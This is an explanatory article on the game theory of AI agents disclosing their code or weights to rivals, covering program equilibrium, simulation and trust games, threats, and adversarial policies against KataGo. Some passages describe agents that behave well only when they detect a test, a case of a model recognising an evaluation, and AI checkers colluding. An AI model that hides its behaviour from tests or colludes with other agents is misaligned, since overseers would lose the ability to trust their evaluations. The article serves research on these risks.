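# Strategic exposure from revealing one's own code or weights to a rival agent

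## Why agents would show each other their code, and what they give away

Here, an agent is software that makes decisions on behalf of a person or an organisation, such as a program that bids in auctions or an AI model that negotiates supply contracts. Its behaviour depends on its source code or, if it is a neural network, on its weights, the learned numbers that, together with the network's architecture, determine what it computes. Strategic exposure is the harm an agent risks when it lets a rival examine its code or weights.

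Agents risk revealing their code to gain each other's trust. Two agents could often gain from an agreement but don't make it because each expects the other to break it. People manage this problem with contracts, courts and reputations. A software agent can also show the other side the code that will carry out its part of the bargain. If the other side can work out from the code that the agent will cooperate, the code serves as proof of intent. The agent that discloses is the revealer, and the agent that examines the disclosure is the inspector. In a two-sided deal, each agent is usually both.

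### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The standard model of an agreement that fails for lack of trust is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
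| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated. Talking beforehand does not help, because either player can promise to cooperate and then defect.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program instead of an action. A computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text before it outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs then follow from the table as before. This is a program game, sometimes called an open-source game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one while the other player's program stays the same. If U₁(p, q) is player 1's payoff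 when player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, then (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium when U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p, and the matching condition holds for player 2.

A short program can sustain cooperation by cooperating if the other program's text is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each earns 3. If A submits any other program instead, B's program defects, and A earns only 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. In the ordinary game, A is tempted to defect because B's cooperation doesn't depend on A's choice. Here, A can't switch to defection without changing the text that B's program reads, which makes B's program defect too.

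The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a clique of identical programs. CliqueBot is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to the code, the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell study sturdier programs that search for a proof that the other side will cooperate.

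Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium with each other. It doesn't guarantee a fair deal either. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome of a game that gives each player at least its "threat point", the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the table above, the threat point is 1. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates only 40% of the time. A earns 1.2 on average and B earns 4.2. Both earn more than 1, so some pair of programs can sustain this deal.

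The model leaves out most of what makes disclosure dangerous. Both players fix their programs before either program reads the other, so neither player can study a rival's code and then write a reply to it. Being read first would not hurt CliqueBot, since the best reply to CliqueBot is another CliqueBot, but it would hurt a program that always cooperates. The model also has a shared computer run both submissions, which guarantees that the disclosed code is the code that runs. Two strangers cannot take this for granted, and without it disclosed code is worthless as proof. Perhaps unsurprisingly, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the field, reported no practical applications of this kind of mutual transparency.

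### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, proposed a way for two AIs to cooperate without verifying each other's running code. Dai compared them to two companies that can either trade or merge. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of this but take on the lasting problem of managers and staff who pursue their own ends. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without that problem by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would have to verify only the new AI, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

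Dai and others worked out the procedure on internet forums from 2009 onward. The first AI, A, proposes a decision procedure for the successor, the second, B, makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree. They then build the successor together, each monitoring the work to make sure the agreed program goes in. Finally, both hand over their resources and shut down. To remove the temptation to hold resources back at the last moment, they can write the successor so that if B fails to transfer its resources, the successor acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and vice versa. The scheme closely resembles CliqueBot, because each side submits a text for the joint machine, which acts for both only if the texts match.

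If A and B merge, A must still inspect the successor's code closely enough to be sure that it pursues the agreed goal and hides no clause in B's favour. To set the weights in the weighted average, each side also needs to know what the other wants. B may gain by misreporting this, so A has a reason to ask to inspect B as well. If the talks then collapse, A keeps whatever it learned.

The proposal also requires two systems to be able to extract and combine their goals. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, expects AIs to do this easily, and infers that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to merge. Critics on the forums replied that a neural network's goals may not be separable from the rest of it. Current AI development favours the critics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation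 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that engineers do not write the system's behaviour by hand, but use automated training to set hundreds of billions to trillions of weights.

### Source code and weights as things to read

Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and a reader can often trace which condition leads to which action. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see this as one advantage of having language models submit programs in games, since people and machines can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify the programs.

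Weights are much harder to read than a clear program. An inspector with the full set can run the network on any input, as often as it likes, and watch the internal activations, but it generally cannot read off a rule such as "keeps its agreements". Weights are therefore poorer evidence of intent, though they are still very good for simulation, which means running a copy of the agent to see what it will do. CliqueBot's exact-match test also works poorly on weights, because two separately trained networks will not have identical weights.

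Showing a rival the code that trained the network does not solve this. Hatta (2026), discussing open-source software and generative AI, observes that even when the training code is fully released, the outcome still depends on the training data, the preprocessing scripts, the random seeds and even the low-level behaviour of the hardware. Weights alone may not be enough either, because a working agent usually also runs on written instructions, tools and settings that an inspector would need to see.

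### How much an inspector can see

Most of the terms for degrees of disclosure come from work on auditing AI companies, where the inspector is an outside evaluator. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds a level just short of white-box. One more level matters between rivals, the verdict, which gives away less than any of these.

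| Access | What the inspector gets |
|---|---|
| None | Only what the agent has done in public |
| Verdict | The answer to a question about the hidden agent, often one bit |
| Black-box | Outputs for whatever inputs the inspector sends |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as output probabilities or some activations |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the agent, without copying its weights |
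| White-box | The weights and architecture themselves, with all activations |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places training data and source code outside this scale and calls access to them "outside-the-box". That makes sense for a neural network, but if the agent is an ordinary written program, its source code is the agent, and reading it is white-box access. An agent can also attach conditions to any of these levels, such as requiring the rival to disclose as much in return.

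Black-box queries expose less than sharing code, but they may not give a rival enough assurance about how the agent will act. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) let each program receive information about its opponent, ranging from nothing to the exact code. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side and takes whatever action the player wants. The paper proves that when both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes (leaving aside players who randomise over programs) are exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Black-box testing is the paper's practical example. The revealer can behave well on the inputs the inspector has tried and defect on all others, so testing deters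 cheating only when the agent cannot tell a test from the real transaction.

In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers found that more transparency allowed more cooperation, but they leave open whether this holds in general. They also don't recommend transparency, because they worry that AI agents meant to check one another might collude instead. In that case, an agreement between two agents is the failure they want to prevent.

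The table orders the levels by how much they expose, not by how much they prove. A reliable verdict that an agent never breaks a certain agreement, on any input, rules out hidden deviations that a million black-box queries could miss. It also reveals far less than the weights do, but it is hard to make such a verdict reliable.

Deeper access carries more risk. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access can use output probabilities to infer a model's size and architecture, and that white-box access creates a risk of tampering and theft of the weights. They think companies can probably contain these risks with technical controls, non-disclosure agreements and supervised document rooms. That seems reasonable for a professional auditor, but a rival has a direct interest in misusing what it sees. If courts could hold the rival to a non-disclosure agreement, they could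 perhaps have enforced the original bargain too.

### Four losses

A hostile agent that inspects another agent's code can harm that agent by predicting its actions, finding its weaknesses, putting pressure on it or copying it.

An inspector that can predict what the revealer will do can choose its best response, the action that earns it the most. If a buyer's code shows that it will pay up to 100, the seller asks for 100. A reveals its code so that B can predict that A will cooperate and rely on it, and the harm comes from whatever else the code reveals. Language models can already make such predictions from short programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments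 and class names removed, and 84.2% with every name scrambled. An opponent that always cooperates is easy to reason about, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones presumably do better.

Code or weights can also reveal weaknesses that make an agent act against its own interest, such as a bug or an odd input that makes a network misjudge an offer. The revealer may not know these weaknesses exist, in which case it cannot weigh them when deciding whether to disclose. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of language-model agents write programs over ten rounds, with each agent seeing its rival's previous program. Agents told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit flaws in the rival's code, while agents told to cooperate mostly wrote defences. Of the programs written after the first round, a language model acting as judge classed only 9.9% as independent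 of the rival's previous program. Exploitation brought only moderate gains. Each agent also saw the history of play, so the experiment does not isolate what the code alone revealed.

Whether a rival gains by pressuring an agent that reveals its code depends on what that agent will concede. In the earlier example of a deal that gives A 1.2 and B 4.2, B can demand the deal by submitting a program that cooperates 40% of the time if A always cooperates, and otherwise defects. If B sees from A's code that A accepts any deal worth more than 1 to it, B can make the demand and get 4.2. If B sees that A defects against anyone who offers less than an even split, the same demand would earn B only 1, so B does better to offer the even split. Without seeing A's code, B would have to guess how A would respond.

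Copying becomes easier with every step down the table. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), on AI auditing, observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings the inspector closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. A rival with white-box access to a neural network has little left to rebuild. It can run the agent for its own purposes and save the cost of developing one. It can also privately test offers, odd inputs and threats on the copy until one works, which exposes the revealer to the other three losses as well. The revealer cannot take the weights back when the agreement ends.

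## When being predictable helps an agent and when it hurts

In a program game, both programs can read each other without effort. In practice, reading an agent takes effort, and sometimes only one side can do it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model this situation as a "simulation game" in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They start from an ordinary game in which two players act at the same time, then let one of them, the inspector, give up an amount c of its payoff to learn which action the other player, the revealer, has chosen. The inspector then plays its best response to that action. The revealer knows that the inspector has this option but not whether the inspector has used it.

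Depending on the game, the option can make both players better off, help one at the other's expense, or leave both worse off.

### A trust game worked in full

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, the arrangement earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have told the AI to defect, in which case it fakes a malfunction and siphons off the whole $150,000. Alice cannot check the AI's instructions, and Bobble earns more by defecting whenever she trusts it, so she declines the offer and neither gains anything.

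Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to hire a programmer, at a cost of $7,000, who runs the AI in a sandbox and sees what it will do. If it cooperates there, she trusts it, and otherwise she walks out. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are now:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
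| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In the equilibrium that makes the deal possible, Alice randomises whether to check and Bobble randomises whether to cooperate. An outcome where she always checks and he always cooperates is unstable, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by skipping the check, and if she always skipped it, Bobble would defect.

Suppose Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble earns 25 if it cooperates, whatever Alice does. If it defects, it earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, for an average of 150(1 − s). Bobble is indifferent when 150(1 − s) = 25, so s = 5/6. Suppose Bobble defects with probability d. Alice earns an average of 25(1 − d) − 100d from blind trust and 25(1 − d) − 7 from simulating. She is indifferent when 100d = 7, so d = 7/100.

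Compared with no deal, Alice then gains $16,250 on average (25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, in thousands of dollars) and Bobble gains $25,000. If Bobble always cooperated and Alice always trusted it, Bobble would earn the same amount and Alice would earn $8,750 more. Of that difference, she spends about $5,830 on programmers, loses about $1,170 to theft, and misses $1,750 in profits when the AI would have defected.

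Sharing the code makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice expects Bobble to defect more than 72% of the time, she expects to do worse by simulating than by walking out, so she walks out. Bobble then has nothing to gain by cooperating, so the old failure is still an equilibrium.

### What a look at the code is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulation as the amount the inspector would gain from a free look. If the revealer plays action b with probability π(b), and u(a, b) is the inspector's payoff when it plays a against b, then

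VoI(π) = Σ_b π(b) · max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ_b π(b) · u(a, b).

The first term is what the inspector earns on average if it sees each action before replying. The second is the most it can earn with a single reply chosen in advance.

In the trust game, if the probability d that the AI defects is below 20%, Alice's best choice without simulating the AI is to trust it. A simulation then helps her only when the AI is about to defect, and it saves her $100,000, so its expected value is $100,000 × d. If d is above 20%, Alice would walk out if she couldn't simulate. A simulation then helps her only when the AI would cooperate, and its expected value is $25,000 × (1 − d). The value peaks at $20,000, when d is exactly 20%. If the programmer charges more than that for a simulation, Alice never simulates and the deal is lost.

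If the inspector simulates only some of the time, the value of information must equal the simulation cost, c. If the information were worth less than c, the inspector would never simulate, and if it were worth more, the inspector would always simulate. When c is 7, Bobble therefore has to defect just often enough to make the information worth 7.

Alice therefore keeps checking at the same rate, 5/6, as checking gets cheaper, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which c doesn't affect. Bobble instead defects less often, and at a cost of $1,000 it would defect 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, except at a finite number of breakpoints, changing c doesn't affect the inspector's strategy and changes the revealer's strategy linearly. Alice gets the whole benefit of cheaper inspection, while Bobble earns 25 at any cost between 0 and 20. A revealer in Bobble's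 position has a strong reason to make inspection cheap enough for the deal to go ahead, but no direct reason to make it any cheaper.

The trust game belongs to a wider class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalized trust games. In these games, both players would do strictly better than in any Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other) if the revealer could openly commit to a single action. They prove that if simulating lowers the inspector's payoff by a small enough amount, any such game has an equilibrium in which the inspector sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in every equilibrium without simulation. The theorem requires that when the inspector has several equally good replies to an action, the revealer gets the same payoff from each. So if distrust of the revealer is the only obstacle to a deal, inspection that takes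 little from the inspector's payoff can remove it.

The occasional defection sustains this equilibrium. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that in many standard economic games, including the textbook case where one firm sets its output before a rival does, even a small cost of observing the first mover eliminates the advantage of moving first. If the rival can already predict the first mover's action, it won't incur the cost of observing it, and the first mover can then change the action unseen. The advantage returns if the players are somewhat less than fully rational. This suggests that publishing an agent's code is not enough to secure the advantage if studying the code is costly and the rival already thinks it knows what the code contains.

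Like black-box testing, simulation works only if the AI cannot tell the sandbox from the real transaction. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a company that thinks its coding assistant is equally likely to be safe or malicious, and runs it on 1,000 tests. If a malicious assistant would write vulnerable code in 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested, a clean record cuts the chance that the assistant is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. If a malicious assistant can recognise tests and behave well in them, a clean record leaves that chance at 50%. By 2025 this was already a practical concern. In one test, Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, was told that a high biology score would prevent its release, and it correctly identified the situation as a test in its written reasoning.

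### Games in which disclosure costs somebody

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so trust can't help them reach a deal that benefits both. Kovařík and colleagues prove in Proposition 22 that if the inspector earns v in equilibrium without simulation, and the revealer −v, then with simulation available at any cost, the inspector earns at least v and the revealer at most −v. In their example, both players pick a whole number from 1 to N, and the revealer loses 1 if the numbers match and gains 1 if they don't. With N = 100, a revealer that picks at random earns 0.98 per round on average. If the inspector can simulate for free, the revealer loses 1 every round. Haggling over a price is close to zero-sum once both sides want the trade, which is why a buyer loses by showing the most it would pay.

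The inspector can also be the one who loses. In what the paper calls the commitment game, the payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's first:

| | Revealer plays L | Revealer plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Inspector plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the revealer does better with L whatever the inspector does, so the inspector plays D. The inspector earns 2 and the revealer earns 1. If the inspector can simulate, the revealer can safely play R, since an inspector that sees R will reply with U. The inspector then earns 1 and the revealer earns 2. Suppose simulating reduces the inspector's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, the inspector simulates half the time, the revealer plays R 95% of the time, and the inspector earns 0.95 instead of 2. The original outcome is also an equilibrium, unless someone pays the inspector to simulate. Although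 the inspector doesn't have to simulate, having the option hurts it by effectively letting the revealer move first. The inspector would do better to refuse access to the code, as long as the revealer could see that it had refused.

In the joint project game, the revealer's predictability hurts both players. The inspector invites the revealer to found a company with it. If the revealer accepts, each earns 100, and the revealer locks its share behind a four-letter password. The inspector can leave the money alone or try one guess. A correct guess brings the inspector's earnings to 200 and leaves the revealer with −10. A wrong guess sends the inspector to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the inspector never guesses and both earn 100. If learning the password through simulation costs less than 100, stealing is profitable. The revealer foresees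 this and turns down the project, so both earn nothing.

In this game, simulation only exposed a secret that had protected the revealer, because the inspector had no doubts about the revealer to settle. Similarly, a country that opens its defences to prove its strength may also show an enemy where those defences are weak.

Some games combine both problems. Kovařík and colleagues construct one in which the revealer chooses between the joint project and a guessing game rigged in its favour. If simulation is impossible, the inspector expects the rigged game and stays away. If simulation is free, the revealer expects theft and stays away. When simulating lowers the inspector's payoff by 101, it is worth doing to guard against the rigged game, but not just to steal. The inspector then simulates a quarter of the time, the revealer almost always chooses the joint project, and they earn about 100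 and 75. The best arrangement in this game is for the rival to be able to read the code, but only with considerable effort.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether disclosure will help an agent is co-NP-hard for games in general, which means that no known method stays fast as games grow. The difficulty comes from games with special patterns of tied payoffs. For almost all other games, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table, as long as simulation takes few resources. An agent that knows the payoffs can therefore usually work out whether disclosure will help it, but real agents often don't know their rivals' payoffs.

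### Publishing a policy but not its random draws

The theft in the joint project is possible only because simulation in this model reveals the password as well as the method the revealer uses to choose it. An agent can publish a policy that includes random choices and still keep the outcome of each one secret.

Matching pennies shows how much being predictable can hurt. Each player shows heads or tails. The inspector wins 1 from the revealer if the coins match and pays the revealer 1 if they differ. Suppose the revealer publishes code that chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. The inspector earns 0 on average whatever it does, as it would without the code. But most software produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number called the seed. If the revealer also publishes the seed, the inspector can compute every choice in advance, and the revealer loses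 1 every round.

An agent that reveals its code can easily keep its random choices unpredictable by drawing a fresh seed from a physical source after the disclosure and keeping that seed secret. Language models can use this defence too, because their weights fix the probability of each possible next word and a separate random draw picks one. An operator who sets the model to always pick the most likely word loses this protection.

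Private draws protect the revealer fully only if its policy has no other weakness. If the code shows heads 60% of the time, the inspector can always show heads and win 0.2 per round on average without knowing any seed. The protection also depends on where the randomness enters. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with robots that play rock-paper-scissors. If a robot picks its move at random, an inspector gains nothing by reading its policy. If its owner instead picks at random among three robots, each with a single fixed move, an inspector that reads the chosen robot learns the move and wins.

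In many games, an agent does even better by publishing a randomized policy. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, study games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and a follower plays a best response after seeing the strategy but not the action drawn from it. They prove that with two players, the leader's lowest equilibrium payoff is at least as high as its lowest Nash payoff in the game where both move at once, and its highest is at least as high as its highest Nash payoff. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) writes this as l ≤ α^L and h ≤ α^H, where l and h are the lowest and highest Nash payoffs and α^L and α^H are the lowest and highest payoffs as leader.

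*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains why a leader that can commit to a mixed strategy can do at least as well as in its favourite Nash equilibrium. It can commit to the strategy it would have played in that equilibrium, and the follower's old reply is still a best response. Often the leader can do better. In one of the paper's examples, the leader earns 1 without commitment. If it commits to an action that looks worse for it, the follower changes its reply and the leader earns 2. If it commits to playing that action 51% of the time and the other action 49% of the time, the follower's reply stays the same and the leader earns 2.49. A leader that can commit only to a single action has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it would have to announce its move in advance, and the follower could then beat it.

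The theorem covers only two players, and von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. It also compares equilibria, in which the leader has chosen the best policy to publish. If an agent's designers expected its policy to stay secret, the policy may do well only while it is secret, and publishing it can greatly lower the agent's payoff.

Private draws can also undermine the trust that disclosure is meant to create. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues returns to a trust game, this time one in which Alice and her partner Bob each get 20 if they cooperate, but Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100 if Bob's robot defects. Alice can pay to learn the robot's policy but not its draws. If the robot always cooperates, Bob is tempted to replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after reading the code. By the same reasoning,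 Bob keeps lowering the rate to 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice expects to break even by trusting the robot. But then she can't recover the cost of looking, so she doesn't look, and cooperation fails just as it would if she couldn't look. The paper proves that reading policies alone fails in this way whenever the revealer can see the inspector's move before it acts.

Alice does better if she can also choose to trust the robot partially, without the robot detecting it. Suppose partial trust pays each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, Alice switches from full to partial trust, which costs Bob money. Bob therefore mostly keeps the rate at about 88%. Full trust is then worth about 6 to Alice, which more than covers the inspection cost of 2. The paper proves a similar result for a broad class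 of games with levels of trust. It also proves that in some games, both players gain if the inspector can read the policy, but not if the inspector can read its random draws. The paper's example adds a password to the partial-trust game. A random password protects Bob's profits, so he is willing to take part.

An agent that reveals its code should therefore use no randomness in the part that carries out a promise, or let the inspector see the random draws, because private randomness would let it cheat a little. Its passwords and its moves in zero-sum contests should instead depend on random draws that nobody else can see.

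### Known thresholds for giving in to threats

Many agents refuse threats as a rule, because an agent known to refuse receives fewer of them. Most would still make an exception when the stakes are very high. An agent that would not hand over $100 to stop someone from scratching a car would presumably do so to stop them from destroying a city. The amount of harm at which the agent gives in lies somewhere between the two, and a rival that finds this threshold in the agent's code can threaten harm just above it.

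Secrecy can make threats against the revealer unprofitable. Suppose a rival wants to extract 30 from the revealer, and preparing a threat costs the rival 0.4 per unit of harm. The revealer gives in to any threat above 50. A rival that knows this threatens 51, spends 20.4 and makes a profit of 9.6. But suppose the rival doesn't know the threshold and thinks any value from 0 to 200 is equally likely. A threat of size x then works with probability x/200. It brings in 0.15x on average and costs 0.4x, so no threat is worth making.

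Whether being predictable helps an agent depends on its threshold and on what rivals already believe about it. A rival loses more from a threat above 75 than the 30 it hopes to gain. A revealer with a threshold above 75 therefore loses nothing by publishing it, and gains if rivals would otherwise guess too low and threaten it.

In the extreme case, the revealer openly commits never to give in. A rival that reads this policy can expect no payment however much harm it threatens, so it has no reason to put resources into a threat. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues supports this argument. It considers games such as Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Chicken has one equilibrium that favours each driver and a third, in which both choose at random, that is worse for both. If someone pays the inspector to simulate the revealer, so that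 it always does, only the equilibrium that favours the revealer survives. The revealer drives straight on, and the inspector sees this and swerves. The paper lists a game about threats as one that works the same way.

This protection depends on the paper's assumption that an inspector always plays its best response to what it sees, and so never carries out a threat that would hurt itself. A rival may instead run a program that punishes every refusal, even when doing so hurts the rival too. If it fixed that program before it read the revealer's code, the revealer's policy comes too late to deter it. The revealer then refuses, the rival punishes the refusal, and both are harmed.

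A policy of never giving in to threats must also have no exceptions, which few designers would want, because an agent that followed it would let a city burn rather than pay $100. The agent would do best with a reputation for never giving in and a hidden exception for enormous threats, but it can hide that exception only while its code is private. Limits on computing power can create similar weaknesses. If a rival can see from the code that an agent stops reasoning after a certain number of steps, it can devise a situation just complicated enough to make the agent choose badly.

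Private randomness offers a compromise. In the example above, a threat of size x costs the rival 0.4x and earns it 30 if the revealer gives in, so the threat loses money on average if the revealer gives in with probability below x/75. The revealer could therefore publish a rule that it gives in to a threat of 51 only 60% of the time. The rival would expect to collect 18 and spend 20.4. For larger threats the probability could rise, and above 75 the revealer could always give in. The rule deters a rival that weighs costs against gains, even though the rival can read it, and it lets the revealer escape the worst harms. But the revealer needs a good estimate of what threats cost its rival, and if a rival threatens 51 anyway, the revealer has a 40% chance of suffering harm it could have paid 30 to avoid.

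## How a rival exploits a policy it can study: evidence from game-playing agents

The games in the previous section are small enough to solve on paper, but a rival facing a neural network has to find its best response by training, even if it holds every weight. Since 2019, researchers have done this to several strong game-playing agents and recorded how much training it took. They call the agent under attack the victim, and they use the term adversarial policy for a policy trained to make the victim lose. A revealer that hands over its weights is in the victim's position, and the inspector is in the attacker's.

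### A fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on what both players do. Let T(s, a, v) be the next state, possibly random, when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v in state s. If the victim is still learning, its behaviour in s keeps changing, and the attacker has to keep up. If the victim's policy π is frozen, the attacker can treat it as one of the rules of the game:

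T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(s).

The attacker's rewards change in the same way. This leaves a Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker in a world with fixed rules, which ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) is designed to solve. The attacker doesn't need to know π, because it can learn how that world responds by playing. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) sets out this reduction and argues that frozen victims are realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an agent called Solly at the bluffing game Liar's Poker, finds that a small network is enough to learn a best response to a frozen copy of Solly.

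Exploitability measures how much a best response gains. For a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(π) = max_α u(α, π) − u\*,

where u(α, π) is the attacker's average payoff from policy α, and u\* is what the attacker would average if both sides played perfectly. In matching pennies, u\* is 0. The 0.2 per round that a revealer loses by showing heads 60% of the time is therefore its exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that covers all n players at once:

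e(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [max_{π′_i} u_i(π′_i, π_−i) − u_i(π)].

Here π_−i stands for the other players' policies. Each bracket is how much player i could gain by switching to its best response, so e(π) is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

Computers can calculate exploitability exactly only in fairly small games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does so for two simplified forms of poker and finds that even an opponent with full knowledge of a near-equilibrium policy can win almost nothing from it. An agent that plays close to equilibrium in such a game therefore risks very little by publishing its policy. In larger games, researchers train an attacker against the policy and measure how well it does. *NashPG* (2025), for example, trains a new attacker for 10,000 updates against each frozen policy. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might exist, so one failed attack doesn't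 show that a policy is safe to disclose.

### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues trained agents to attack simulated robots. Other researchers had trained these robots for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attackers had access to the victims' actions but not their weights or activations. Each attacker trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of its victim's total, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

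In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normally trained blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which could see the position of its opponent's joints, lost its balance. When the researchers hid the adversarial blocker's real position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. Hiding the normal blocker's position made the runner do worse, and it lost 78% of the time. The adversarial blocker had therefore learned to win by confusing this runner with what it saw, rather than by blocking it.

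The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attacker also did badly when the wrestlers had simpler four-legged bodies, because it had fewer joints it could use to confuse the victim.

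### The attack on KataGo

The robots may have been easy to exploit because they were not especially good at their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker had "gray-box" access, meaning it could run KataGo's neural network on any board position and read the output, but had no access to the weights.

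The attacker used this access in its look-ahead search. A Go program chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations, and it normally picks the opponent's moves in that tree the same way it picks its own. The attacker instead drew a move from KataGo's network at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. It trained only on its own moves, in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and working up to the latest. The early versions were available because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history.

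The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious flaw. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which would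 take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go.

The flaw was also simple enough for a person to exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from records of the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. A rival that finds a weakness by studying disclosed weights may therefore be able to exploit it later without the weights or much computing power.

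### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games when they searched 4,096 positions per move.

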